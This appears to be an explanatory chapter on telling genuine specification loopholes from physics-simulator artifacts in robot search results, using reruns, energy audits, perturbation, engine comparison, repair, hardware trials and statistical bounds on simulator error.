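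An exact replay shows only that the run is repeatable, and it prevents the robot from reacting to any change. If the walking robot repeats its recorded commands on a slightly slipperier floor, it will probably fall, even if its controller could have kept it upright. Zhou and colleagues limited this problem by making each change only 0.1 s before the suspicious event. To test a whole walk, the engineer should let the controller sense and respond as usual, and accept that the runs will differ.

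### Shortening the time step

Halving the time step requires changing one number and roughly doubles the computing time. It reveals errors caused by dividing time into steps, such as energy that the integrator wrongly adds and collisions that are detected late. The controller has to keep its original rate, because a controller that acts once per physics step would otherwise act twice as often.

Contact-rich motion can diverge under a shorter time step even when nothing is wrong with the simulator. Suppose the shorter step moves one of a robot's feet by a thousandth of a millimeter, and each footfall multiplies the difference by five, because a foot that lands slightly earlier or at a slightly different angle gets a different push from the floor. After eight footfalls the difference is 5⁸ × 0.001 mm, or about 39 cm, so the robot may clip the table in one run and miss it in the other. A real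 robot would diverge in the same way if it started a thousandth of a millimeter to the left. Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael (2026), in *Diagnosing Faults in Reinforcement Learning Simulators with Canonical Polynomial Invariants*, found that this kind of amplification limited how far they could compare releases of a simulated double pendulum.

The engineer should therefore compare scores over many runs instead of single trajectories. One way is to run the finding 100 times at each time step, with tiny random differences in the starting pose, and average the results. The distances below, in meters, are invented to show three patterns:

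| Time step | Slide caused by step errors | Slide caused by soft contacts | Collision with the table |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 ms | 5.9 | 5.9 | 5.3 |
| 2 ms | 3.0 | 5.6 | 5.2 |
| 1 ms | 1.5 | 5.5 | 5.3 |
| 0.5 ms | 0.7 | 5.4 | 5.2 |

In the first pattern, the distance halves each time the time step is halved and approaches zero, so the robot moves only because of the step error. In the second, the distance levels off at about 5.3 m. Most of that slide would remain with an infinitely short step, but it could still be an artifact, because MuJoCo's default contacts remove an overlap gradually, with a time constant of 20 milliseconds, and shortening the time step doesn't make them stiffer. The collision shows no trend, as expected of a behavior that doesn't depend on the time step.

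Small differences between the averages or between pass rates may be due to chance. If about 90 of 100 runs satisfy the formula at each time step, a gap of up to about eight runs between two time steps is unremarkable.

### An energy audit

Suppose a 10 kg robot starts at rest on flat ground and reaches 4 m/s. Its kinetic energy is

½ × 10 × 4² = 80 J

To find how much of this energy came from the motors, the engineer multiplies each joint's torque by its speed and by the length of the time step, then adds up the results for all joints and steps. Suppose the total is 30 J. A loose specification can't explain the other 50 J, because it can permit a strange way of moving but can't supply the energy for it.

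*Physics-Informed Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) applies the same check to learned simulators. It defines the energy error as the absolute difference between the change in total energy and the work done by the actuators.

The engineer should check for ordinary sources of energy before attributing the extra energy to the engine. If the robot's center of mass ended 10 cm lower than it started, gravity supplied about 10 J. A spring in the leg may have been under tension at the start, or a moving object may have pushed the robot. But friction makes the discrepancy larger. If the feet lost 15 J by rubbing on the floor, the engine must have added 65 J.

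Calculating the work done by each force can show where the energy came from. A fixed floor can return energy a foot has put into it, but it can't add any over a complete contact. Le Lidec and colleagues show that the contact formulation in MuJoCo and Drake breaks this rule for sliding bodies, because the floor can push upward on a body that is already rising. If the floor's work accounts for only 10 of the unexplained 50 J, the engineer should look for the rest in the integrator and the joints.

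Unaccounted-for energy proves that the simulator is at fault somewhere, but the finding may not depend on that fault. With only the 30 J from its motors, the robot could still have reached √(2 × 30 ÷ 10), or about 2.4 m/s. The formula requires it to travel 5 m in 10 s, an average of 0.5 m/s. At that speed, a 10 kg robot has only 1.25 J of kinetic energy. The same behavior might therefore satisfy the formula at a lower speed, without the extra energy.

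The simulator can still be the cause of a finding when its energy balance holds. If a simulated motor follows commands that no real motor could, the added energy is counted as motor work and the balance still holds. The check also misses excessive grip, because the floor does no work on a foot that doesn't slip. Gains and losses can cancel over a whole run, so the engineer should check the balance at every time step.

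Working simulators also gain or lose a little energy, so the result needs a baseline from an ordinary gait. Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael similarly use a trusted simulator as the baseline for a suspect one. They divide runs from each into 32 blocks and test whether the suspect's errors tend to be larger. Besides energy, they check geometric facts such as cos²θ + sin²θ = 1, which must hold for every joint angle. In data without measurement noise, the method identified the violated law for all 15 planted faults. In the seven cases with a single wrong parameter, such as the mass of one link, they could also identify the parameter. Faults that arise by accident may be harder to trace.

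The same accounting works for quantities other than energy. A stack of ten solar panels facing the sun can't absorb more direct light than falls on the top one, so comparing the light absorbed with the light available would have exposed the stacked panels in the solar search.

### Checking how deep bodies overlap

A contact that has just begun can't be deeper than the distance the bodies moved toward each other in one step. The can was drifting at 0.2 m/s, so it could move only 0.8 mm in the 4 ms step. But PhysX computed an overlap of 27.5 mm with the basket wall. The two pieces had been 21 mm apart when the step began, so there was no real contact. PhysX separated them at once, and the 10 g can gained 2.4 J.

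Zhou and colleagues then ran PhysX's contact code outside the simulator on the recorded positions and traced the error to a fixed threshold. When the code measures the distance between two shapes, it treats any triangle smaller than about 1.7 cm² as a line. This is harmless for a large box but causes errors with the basket wall, which consists of small, thin pieces.

A shorter time step would not have fixed this error and could have made its effect worse. In the can task, the typical false overlap was 21.5 mm. Removing it in 4 milliseconds takes a speed of 5.4 m/s, and doing so in 2 milliseconds would take 10.8 m/s.

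Harmless overlap is also common. In one benchmark, 650 of 2,000 stored starting scenes had objects up to 37.7 mm inside the floor or table. MuJoCo pushed them out before the robot began to act, and the policy succeeded about as often as in the other scenes. Automatic alarms therefore need checking. When people checked flagged events in two other benchmarks, they judged only 26 and 30 percent to be real artifacts. In the second, 8 of 62 contacts shallower than 3 mm were real artifacts, compared with 24 of 38 for the deeper kinds.

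### Perturbing masses, friction and delays

The masses, friction coefficients and motor delays in a simulator are estimates. In a perturbation test, the engineer varies them within plausible limits, reruns the finding each time and counts how often it still works. This takes many runs, but modern simulators can run thousands of robots at once on graphics processors, as *The Reality Gap in Robotics* points out.

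The limits should come from measurements where possible. Lupu and colleagues put their robot on a tilted plate of the floor material and measured a friction coefficient of 0.6. They pressed one leg down on a kitchen scale to measure its joint's stiffness. They also found that the cheaper of their motors responded one time step late, a delay their simulation left out. Someone testing a finding on that robot could keep friction close to 0.6 but should try delays of zero, one and two steps.

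Changing one quantity at a time shows which one the finding depends on. If a small motor delay stops the slide, the engineer knows to measure the delay in the real motors. Changing all the quantities together is also worthwhile, because a gait may work on a slippery floor or with a late motor but fail with both.

Passing this test shows only that a finding doesn't depend on the exact values that changed. When Zhou and colleagues placed the can at 300 positions in its basket without a robot, PhysX threw it out in 91 percent of them, and in 90 percent when the can was ten times as heavy. The shapes caused the false contact, so changing the mass hardly affected how often it occurred.

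#### From noise envelopes to domain randomization

Nick Jakobi, who evolved robot controllers at the University of Sussex, added noise to the simulation during the search. In 1995 he, Phil Husbands and Inman Harvey reported that controllers transferred best to a small wheeled robot when the simulated noise was about as strong as the real noise. When the simulated noise was too strong, the search could find behaviors that relied on it.

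Two years later Jakobi proposed the radical envelope-of-noise hypothesis. It separates the simulator features that the desired behavior needs, which should have real counterparts, from everything else. The simulator varies the needed features slightly between trials, so that a controller learns to tolerate small errors in them, and varies everything else so much that a controller can't score well by relying on it.

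For the walking robot, the needed features include gravity, the masses of the legs and the approximate grip of the floor. They don't include how the engine separates overlapping bodies. Suppose the search scores each gait under six contact settings, and the slide covers 5.9 m under one of them and nothing under the others. The slide then averages about 1 m, so the search would favor an ordinary gait that covers 5.3 m under all six.

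Robotics researchers now call this approach domain randomization, a name that Josh Tobin and others made popular in 2017 when they trained vision systems on images with random colors and lighting. For walking robots, researchers usually vary masses, friction, motor strength and delays. They rarely vary the engine's own contact settings, to which Jakobi's argument applies most directly, so all the variants tend to share the same contact errors.

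Accounts differ on how much teams still rely on randomization. Morgenstein, Masetty and colleagues (2026), in *Too Much of a Good Thing*, write that excessive randomization makes policies overcautious and that teams have largely replaced it with careful measurement of the robot. Lupu and colleagues (2026) still list intensive randomization as a way to stop policies from exploiting a simulator. Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael complain that researchers usually randomize over the gap between simulator and reality instead of finding out where it is. Morgenstein and colleagues build humanoid robots at Apptronik, so their view may reflect what works for large, expensive machines that the team can measure thoroughly.

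#### The objection about delicate loopholes

The main objection to perturbation is that it discards real but delicate loopholes along with the artifacts. Suppose a loophole works only at friction coefficients between 0.55 and 0.65. If the engineer varies friction evenly from 0.3 to 0.9, the loophole works in one run out of six and looks like an artifact. But if the building's floor has a coefficient of 0.6, the loophole will work there every time. The *Q\*bert* bug, a real example, worked in only some of the evaluation runs even though it was in the game the program was playing.

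One reply is to vary each quantity only within the engineer's uncertainty about it. If measurements put the floor's friction coefficient between 0.57 and 0.63, the loophole passes every time. This works for one known floor, but a robot sold to the public will walk on many floors, and the loophole may work on some of them.

Another test is to let the search adjust the behavior to each variant. A recorded gait may fail on a slipperier floor while a slightly slower version still exploits the same gap in the formula. If the search finds such a version for nearly every floor, the loophole is robust. However, the search can also adjust an exploit of the contact model, so this result doesn't rule out an artifact.

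A loophole that seldom works can still do harm. One that works once in a hundred runs will occur about 100 times in 10,000 runs, and a robot that keeps learning after deployment can adapt to the floor it actually walks on, which could make the loophole work more often.

The most practical approach is to use perturbation to decide which findings to examine first, and to set the fragile ones aside for a repair or a physical trial rather than discard them. This takes more work, but it keeps the real loopholes on the list.

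### Changing the solver or the engine

If the slide persists with a shorter time step and different friction, the contact equations may be wrong. To check, the engineer can change the contact solver's settings or simulate the robot in another physics engine. This is most useful when the finding involves a kind of contact that engines are known to handle differently.

Le Lidec and colleagues compared contact methods by writing all of them into one program, so that differences elsewhere in the engines wouldn't affect the results. Several situations separated the methods:

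- **Sliding.** A cube that should have slid in a straight line drifted sideways when the method replaced the friction cone with a pyramid. With the method used in MuJoCo and Drake, the cube bounced slightly and lost energy at the wrong rate.
- **A heavy body on a light one.** With a 1,000 kg cube on a 1 g cube, methods that solve one contact at a time ran out of iterations and produced unrealistic motion. Their accuracy improved as the two masses became more alike.
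- **More contacts than necessary.** A cube resting on four corners can stay still under many different combinations of forces, and the methods chose different ones. The motion is the same, but a formula that limits the force on a foot could pass under one method and fail under another.
- **Soft contacts.** A four-legged robot stood still while something pushed it from the side. With soft contacts, its feet oscillated sideways instead of staying in place.

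Simulators differ far less when objects move without contact. *RFW-W* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that 199 of 200 jointed objects passed a one-second test in all four simulators when their bases were fixed and no motor was acting.

A different result in another engine doesn't show which engine is right. *Quantifying the Reality Gap in Robotic Manipulation Tasks* (2018) reviews several comparisons, and no engine was best at every task in any of them. In one, PhysX did better than Bullet for simple shapes but worse for complicated ones. *Let's Push Things Forward* (2019), a survey of robot pushing, describes a comparison in which MuJoCo did best in robotics trials and game engines did best in game-like ones. The engines have changed since these comparisons were made.

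Settings can matter as much as the choice of engine. In MuJoCo, the can flew out of 5 percent of the positions with default settings and 42 percent when Zhou and colleagues made the contacts faster. In a related test in Bullet, the can flew out at about 1 m/s by default and at 10 m/s with a stronger overlap correction. According to *Validating Robotics Simulators on Real-World Impacts* (2021), Bullet's solver may stop at a maximum number of iterations before it has finished. It is therefore reasonable to try more iterations, but in PhysX they nearly doubled the can's exit speed because the solver enforced the false contact more thoroughly.

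Changing the engine also alters many things at once. *PhySA* (2026) describes a training method that cut a simulated humanoid's joint accelerations by a factor of about 2.5 in MuJoCo but made no significant difference in Isaac, which uses PhysX. The paper attributes this mainly to how the two engines integrate motion, but doesn't test the explanation. It suggests running Isaac with MuJoCo's time step as a test.

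#### Parameters fitted to one engine

Morgenstein and colleagues describe another problem, which they call simulator lock-in. Engineers adjust a simulator until it matches measurements of the robot, but engines implement physics differently, so the values that work in one may not work in another. Fitting a new engine takes so much effort that teams stay with the one they have.

If the argument is right, copying the walking robot's settings into a second engine is an unfair test. The friction and damping values may partly compensate for errors in the first engine and introduce errors in the second, which alone could stop the slide. The position paper includes a case study of one robot and doesn't measure how much accuracy fitted values lose in another engine. Work on the Open Ant offers some support. Lupu and colleagues stopped its simulated sliding by adjusting two settings of MuJoCo's contact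 formula, and those settings can't simply be copied into an engine with a different formula.

The engineer can fit the second engine to the same measurements of the real robot, or transfer the motion instead of the motor commands. Morgenstein and colleagues trained a walking policy in a simplified simulator, along with a network that predicted the robot's next pose. They then trained a new policy in a carefully fitted MuJoCo model, rewarding it for matching those poses, and ran it on the real robot. Applied to a finding, this method would test whether the second engine allows the same movement with different torques. If the new policy can't reproduce the movement, the training may have failed, or the movement may be impossible in that engine.

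### Repairing the fault and searching again

Once the engineer suspects a particular fault, the strongest test in simulation is to repair it and run the whole search again. Replaying only the old finding could miss another way to exploit the same fault, or a version of the finding that doesn't depend on it.

Zhou and colleagues did this for the can by reducing PhysX's threshold. The new threshold removed all 20 false contacts they had traced and left four real ones unchanged. They then ran one policy 100 more times on five container tasks. The policy succeeded in 98 runs, compared with 89 before the repair, and the number of runs with an artifact fell from 12 to zero. On 39 other tasks, the success rate hardly changed, which suggests the repair affected little else. They didn't retrain the policy, but someone testing a specification would need to do so by repeating the search.

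A repair can give misleading results, as an earlier attempt shows. The team limited how fast PhysX could push overlapping bodies apart. The limit worked well when applied for only a fraction of a second around each artifact, and it changed no outcomes in 133 runs without an artifact. But when the team left it on for entire runs, success on one task fell from 90 to 50 percent. An engineer who made the same change to the walking robot's simulator might see the slide disappear because the robot could no longer walk properly. Running some ordinary gaits after each repair would reveal this problem.

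If the finding returns after a clean repair, the fault wasn't necessary for it. If the search settles on an ordinary gait, the finding was probably an artifact, although the engineer should repeat the search with different random seeds in case it missed the behavior. The search may also return a new exploit, as it did after Brenner and colleagues penalized the floating panels. An engineer who stops when the designs look reasonable will miss any exploit that looks normal.

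### Replaying it on hardware

A physical trial is the most expensive test and the only one that involves the real floor and motors. If the robot satisfies the formula in the building and violates the intent in the same way as it did in simulation, the specification has a defect. If the robot can't reproduce the behavior, the simulated behavior was an artifact, but the engineer still has to consider whether a slightly different version of it would work.

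Testing only the part of the finding that is in doubt may be enough. For the jittering feet, someone can send the same fast commands to the real motors and see whether the robot moves across the floor, without running a whole walk.

A calculation and a scale may be enough to check the table. Suppose the table is 40 cm deep, the robot pushes it 40 cm above the floor, and its legs don't slide. The table tips when the push exceeds half the table's weight. A 10 kg robot with a friction coefficient of 0.6 can push steadily with at most 0.6 × 98 N, or about 59 N, so it can tip a table of up to about 12 kg. Running into the table could briefly produce a larger force. If the real table weighs 5 kg, the robot can almost certainly tip it, but if it weighs 40 kg, a steady push won't.

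### Five findings

The table below shows reported and predicted test results for five findings. An asterisk marks a reported result, and the other entries are predictions based on how each fault works. The finding about a collision with a table is hypothetical. For the solar designs, perturbation means moving the panels by a few millimeters.

| Test | Twitching swimmers | Floating panels | Ray-tracer slivers | Jittering feet | Knocked-over table |
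|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rerun | Recurs | Recurs | Recurs | Recurs | Recurs |
| Shorter time step | Speed falls | No change | No change | Unclear | No change |
| Conservation and overlap | More energy than the muscles supplied | Light balances, but nothing supports the weight | More light absorbed than arrived | May balance | Balances |
| Perturbation | May survive | Survives | Gain falls as shadows return | Weakens with slower motors | Depends on the table's weight |
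| Another engine | Disappears with a better integrator | Survives if it models only light | Disappears if it detects close surfaces | Depends on its contact and motor models | Survives if the table weighs the same |
| Repair and new search | Realistic swimming* | Slivers* | Other designs* | Policies that walk on the robot* | Collision recurs if the table can still fall |
| Hardware | Not applicable | Panels would fall | Top panel would shade the rest | Robot can't reproduce it* | Weigh the table, then try it |
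| Verdict | Simulation artifact | Simulation artifact | Simulation artifact | Simulation artifact, exact cause undecided | Undecided |

The floating panels would pass most of the tests because the simulator calculated light correctly. Only a check on the panels' weight, which the simulator left out, reveals the fault. If the engineer only counted passed tests, this finding would look more genuine than the jittering feet.

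The physical Open Ant couldn't reproduce the jittering feet, so they are an artifact on that robot. It is unclear whether the contacts or the motor model mattered more. The result also doesn't show whether the jitter is an artifact on the walking robot, which has different feet and motors and may be able to creep a little by shaking its feet.

The collision can't be judged until someone weighs the table. Even if the table is too heavy to fall, the formula still needs testing with the building's lighter objects.

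## When a bound on simulator error settles the question

Replaying or repairing a finding settles only that finding. If the engineer knew how much the simulator could differ from the real robot, they could settle some findings by arithmetic, without a physical trial of each. A robot whose torso clears the height limit by 12 cm in simulation will also clear it in the building if the simulated height is never wrong by more than 5 cm.

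### Conformance between a model and a system

Engineers call this kind of closeness conformance. Abbas, Hoxha and colleagues (2014), in *Conformance Testing as Falsification for Cyber-Physical Systems*, define it for a model and its implementation, which may be a more detailed model or a physical machine. Both start in the same condition and receive the same inputs. Their trajectories conform, up to a time T, if two conditions hold:

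- For every moment t in the first trajectory, the second contains a moment s with |t − s| < τ at which the outputs differ by less than ε.
- The same is true with the trajectories exchanged.

If the system switches between modes, as a car switches gears, the same number of switches must also have occurred before each of the two moments. The two systems conform if their trajectories conform for every starting condition and every input.

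The time allowance τ keeps a small delay from looking like a large error. Suppose the real robot starts 0.2 s late and then walks exactly like the simulated one, at 0.5 m/s. Once both are walking, they stay 10 cm apart, but with τ slightly above 0.2 s they conform even for a tiny ε.

The allowance also hides some differences. If τ is 0.05 s and the engineer compares only foot positions, a foot that shakes 20 times a second conforms with one that shakes 30 times a second over the same distance, because each foot reaches every position of the other within 0.05 s. The motors would have to work much harder in the second case.

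Abbas and colleagues recommend checking conformance as well as the specification, because an implementation that stays close to the model should also behave like it in ways the specification does not constrain.

### From a bound to a verdict

The simplest case has no time allowance. Suppose the simulated and real values of x and h differ by at most δ at every moment. Then

|real robustness − simulated robustness| ≤ δ

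This holds because, when the simulated robot is farthest ahead, the real robot is at most δ behind it. The real robot's farthest point is therefore at most δ short of the simulated robot's. Swapping the two robots in this argument shows that it is also at most δ beyond it. The same argument applies to the lowest torso height. Robustness is the smaller of the two resulting scores, so it can't change by more than δ if neither score does.

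Suppose a new search returns a collision in which the robot knocks over the table and reaches 5.4 m, and its torso never drops below 0.42 m. The collision's robustness is min(0.4, 0.12) = 0.12.

| | δ = 0.05 m | δ = 0.2 m |
|---|---|---|
| Farthest point of the real robot | at least 5.35 m | at least 5.2 m |
| Lowest height of the real torso | at least 0.37 m | at least 0.22 m |
| Real robustness | at least 0.07 | at least −0.08 |
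| Does the real robot satisfy the formula? | yes | unknown |

With the larger δ, the robot may still succeed, but the bound can't guarantee it. No value of δ can prove that a finding is a simulation artifact, because the actual error could be small enough to leave its robustness positive.

Using one δ for both signals can also waste information. Errors in distance accumulate as the robot walks, while errors in torso height may not. If x can be wrong by 0.2 m but h only by 0.05 m, the margins are at least 0.2 and 0.07, and the formula holds after all. But the distance between two robots can be wrong by 2δ, because their positions can each be wrong by δ in opposite directions.

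Allowing for timing error requires stricter time windows. The real robot may reach a given point up to τ seconds later than the simulated one, so the engineer should count only the distance the simulated robot covers in the first 10 − τ seconds, check its torso until 10 + τ seconds, and then subtract ε from the result.

### The violation needs a margin too

A finding must also violate the intent, so it is not enough to prove that the real robot satisfies the formula. Suppose the middle of the tabletop is normally 0.7 m above the floor, and the engineer counts the table as knocked over if that point drops below 0.5 m. In the simulation it ends at 0.2 m, which is 0.3 m below the threshold. If the simulator's error is at most 0.05 m for the table as well as the robot, the real table also falls and the specification has a defect.

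In a milder finding, the robot brushes past the table and pushes it 12 cm, while the engineer would tolerate 10 cm. Robustness is still 0.12, but the push exceeds the tolerance by only 2 cm. With the same bound, the real table might move anywhere between 7 and 17 cm. The robot would certainly satisfy the formula, but it might stay within the engineer's tolerance.

The bound therefore has to cover everything that makes the behavior objectionable. Measurements of the robot in an empty room don't bound the error in the table's motion. Even with the table there, a small bound may not exist for a collision that barely tips the table over, since a slightly weaker push would let it fall back onto its legs. The engineer needs a collision that pushes the table well past its tipping point. If nobody can express the violation as a number, someone has to judge whether every behavior within the bound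 would still be unacceptable.

### Estimating the gap from paired runs

No engineer can measure the gap for every possible behavior, so statistical methods estimate it from a sample. Akella, Ubellacker and Ames (2022), in *Safety-Critical Controller Verification via Sim2Real Gap Quantification*, drew random positions and commands, ran each pair on a real robot for a short step, and compared the result with the model's prediction. Their estimate is simply the largest gap in N such comparisons. With confidence

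1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

at most a share p of further draws will have a larger gap. The estimate is too low only if all N draws miss the worst share p of cases, and the chance of that is (1 − p)ᴺ.

For a fleet of small wheeled robots, 600 samples gave a bound on simulator error that covers at least 99.5 percent of draws. For a four-legged robot, 100 samples gave 97 percent coverage, and both results hold with 95 percent confidence. Akella and colleagues then added random errors up to the size of the bound at every step of the model and adjusted their controllers until they rarely failed in this noisier simulation. On hardware, all 40 runs with the wheeled robots and all 10 with the four-legged robot succeeded, though ten successes are still compatible with a failure rate of up to about 26 percent.

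Their gap covers one step of the model, which lasts 0.1 s for the four-legged robot, while the walking robot's formula covers 10 s, or 100 such steps. If exactly 97 percent of steps were within the bound and the steps were independent, only about 5 percent of runs would stay within it for all 100 steps.

Errors can also add up. If the simulator moves the robot 1 cm too far in every step, it overstates the distance by 1 m after 100 steps, so a real 4.4 m becomes 5.4 m in simulation. Independent random errors of up to 1 cm in either direction would typically add up to only about 6 cm. The added noise may therefore understate the effect of an error that is always in the same direction, such as too much grip, unless the controller corrects for it.

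Comparing whole runs avoids both problems. Conformal prediction, a statistical method that turns past errors into a bound on the next one, needs few runs to do this. *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications* (2025) uses it to forecast whether a running system will satisfy its formula. The method subtracts the true robustness from the predicted robustness for each run in a calibration set, and uses the differences to bound the error of a new prediction.

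The same calculation works if a simulated run replaces the forecast. Suppose the engineer runs 19 gaits in both the simulator and the building, and the simulator overstates robustness by at most 0.08 across those gaits. If a twentieth gait comes from the same source, each of the 20 is equally likely to have the largest overstatement, so there is at most a 5 percent chance that the new one exceeds 0.08. A simulated robustness of 0.12 then means a real robustness of at least 0.04 with 95 percent probability. To cover the violation as well, the engineer can compute the overstatements of robustness and of the violation margin for each pair of runs and record the larger one.

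This 95 percent is an average over possible sets of 19 runs, and the bound from any one set may cover more or less than that. Under the formula that Akella and colleagues use, an engineer needs 59 runs to be 95 percent confident that the bound from one particular set covers at least 95 percent of further runs.

Bounding robustness directly also ignores harmless errors. If the real robot swerves 30 cm farther to the side than the simulated one, the trajectories differ a lot, but the formula's score doesn't change.

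### Does the bound hold for the behavior the search chose?

All these guarantees concern a new run from the same source as the measurements, and a search doesn't draw its findings from that source. The four-legged robot in Akella and colleagues' tests received only commands for walking speed and turning rate, which its built-in controller converted into steps. No such command would make it shake its feet 20 times a second, so their bound doesn't apply to that behavior.

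The problem remains even if the search draws its behaviors from the same source. A bound that covers 99.5 percent of behaviors can fail for 500 out of 100,000, and a search that keeps the highest scores favors any of those 500 whose errors raise the score.

Rare cases can be easy for a search to reach. *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) gives results from a yearly competition between falsification tools. One task is to make a car with an automatic transmission reach a speed of 120 within 20 seconds. With the inputs restricted to a fixed format, a tool called Part-X estimated that at most 0.06 percent of them would succeed. It still found one in each of ten attempts, after about 30 simulations on average, whereas random testing found none in ten attempts of up to 1,500 simulations each. These inputs break a requirement and don't exploit a simulator error,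 so the comparison is only an analogy, but a search could find the exceptions to a bound on simulator error in the same way.

Data from ordinary operation are an especially unreliable basis for a bound on simulator error. The learned simulator for ANYmal D was accurate on recordings of normal walking, but it produced policies that fell. Singh also checked the simulator's own measure of uncertainty, the disagreement among its several predictions. Over 100 steps, the measure ranked predictions well from most to least accurate. But only 4.6 percent of outcomes were within one standard deviation of the prediction, compared with 68 percent for a well-calibrated estimate. An engineer could use such a measure to choose what to test next, but not to bound the simulator's error.

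Some methods try to extend the guarantee beyond the sampled behavior. The 2025 forecasting method, for example, allows the new runs to come from a somewhat different source than the calibration runs. Any such method needs a limit on that difference, and a search for extreme behavior may exceed it.

*Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (2026) instead bounds the simulation gap over the whole range of states, with a stated probability. The bound depends on a Lipschitz constant, which limits how fast a quantity can change from one state to the next. If the gap can grow by at most 2 cm for each centimeter of foot movement, and every possible foot position is within 1 cm of a measured one, the gap is at most 2 cm larger than the largest measured value.

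Contact makes this assumption doubtful. When the can shot out of its basket, a small change in position could have determined whether the physics engine computed a false contact. Near such a bug, the gap changes extremely fast. An engineer who estimates the constant from ordinary runs would probably miss this and get a bound that is far too small.

### Sampling near the finding

The engineer can fix the mismatch by measuring the simulator's error in situations close to the finding. For the collision, this means slightly varying the robot's starting pose, its speed and the table's position, then running each variant in both the simulator and the building. For the guarantee to hold, the engineer has to choose the range of variation before seeing the physical results, draw the variants at random and include every run. The resulting bound covers further variants drawn from that range but doesn't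 apply to other findings.

Fremont and colleagues managed about 25 track runs in half a day. At that pace, 19 runs would take a morning and 59 would take more than a day, and someone would also have to put the table back after each run. Raising the coverage to 99 percent, with 95 percent confidence, requires 299 runs, or about six days.

Bounding the simulator's error may be pointless for a single finding. If the real robot knocks over the table and satisfies the formula on the first run, the engineer doesn't need a bound. If it fails to do so on all 19 runs, those failures are better evidence than any estimate of the gap between the simulator and reality.

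A bound is more useful for a large group of similar findings. Suppose the search returns 300 collisions in which the robot walks normally into light furniture. The engineer can draw 59 of them at random, rerun them in the building and use the largest overstatement as a bound for the whole group. With 95 percent confidence, the bound fails for at most 15 of the 300, so most findings with margins larger than the bound must be real. Choosing the 59 highest-scoring collisions instead would not give this guarantee.

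Measurements of ordinary walking already cover the robot's approach to the furniture, so the engineer needs new data mainly for the collision itself. The engineer most needs to check strange movements, such as sliding on shaking feet, but has no such measurements to build on for those.

### How ARCH-COMP checks counterexamples

The falsification competition has a simpler way to check a result. Each team runs its own tool on its own computers and submits the input signals that are supposed to violate a requirement. Since 2021, the organizers have rerun submitted inputs in an independent checker. According to Khandait and colleagues, it checks that

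- the inputs are within the range the model permits
- the reported verdict is correct
- the reported robustness agrees with the verdict.

These checks catch some subtle mistakes. In a fuel-control task, the throttle angle had to stay below 61.2 degrees. Two tools kept their values below the limit, but the submission format rounded some of them up to exactly 61.2, and the checker rejected them. Another tool, FalCAuN, evaluates formulas only at separate points in time. If a formula requires something to happen eventually and it happens between two of those points, the tool can report a violation that didn't occur.

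The checker confirmed none of the ten violations that Part-X reported for each of two fuel-control requirements, and Khandait and colleagues don't explain these cases individually. They plan to investigate all the disagreements, some of which may come from bugs in the checker. The checker also doesn't yet support the aircraft model or the five synthetic models, although Khandait, Lyu and colleagues (2025) wrote in *ARCH-COMP 2025 Category Report* that they had extended their scripts to the synthetic ones.

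Every model in the competition is a program, so a violation that recurs in the program is valid by definition. The check doesn't compare the model with a real car or aircraft. One competing tool, ARIsTEO, faces a small version of the simulator error problem because it searches for violations in a fast, learned substitute for a slow model. It tests those violations on the original model, and when one is spurious, it uses the result to improve the substitute and searches again.

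Specification testers could likewise make a habit of submitting their exact inputs for others to rerun. They would also have to submit the simulator's version and settings, and a rule or recording that lets others judge whether the behavior violated the task's intent.

### Official requirements on simulation

Regulators have to decide how far to trust simulation when manufacturers use it to get automated vehicles approved. Their rules, too, concern tests against fixed requirements and apply to specification testing only by analogy.

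In June 2026 a United Nations forum approved the first global rules for fully autonomous driving systems, as UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports. The regulation isn't in force yet. In a notice dated 30 July, the United Nations (2026) says it will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of the parties to the underlying agreement object within six months (by the end of January 2027).

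GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarizes a separate proposal for a global technical regulation that combines virtual, track and road tests with a safety case. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* describes a requirement to show that the test methods are credible, including simulation toolchains and physical tests. Manufacturers must also report serious incidents after approval, which could expose problems that the simulations missed.

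A June 2026 proposal listed by GlobalAutoRegs would require manufacturers to document the scope of each simulation toolchain and identify its limitations. In an explanatory proposal from April 2026, also listed by GlobalAutoRegs, the European Commission expects virtual confirmatory tests to stay within the toolchain's scope and capability.

Similar requirements exist for less automated cars. The United Nations regulation on driver assistance has an annex of principles for assessing the credibility of virtual toolchains. A European Commission regulation covers the approval of automated driving systems in fully automated vehicles. The Commission's research service, the JRC, has published technical guidance on assessing virtual toolchains.

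With a documented scope, an adversarial tester would know which findings the simulator can support. If a manufacturer has validated its simulator only for braking on dry roads and the search returns a car that gains time by skidding on ice, the tester should check that finding on a real track.
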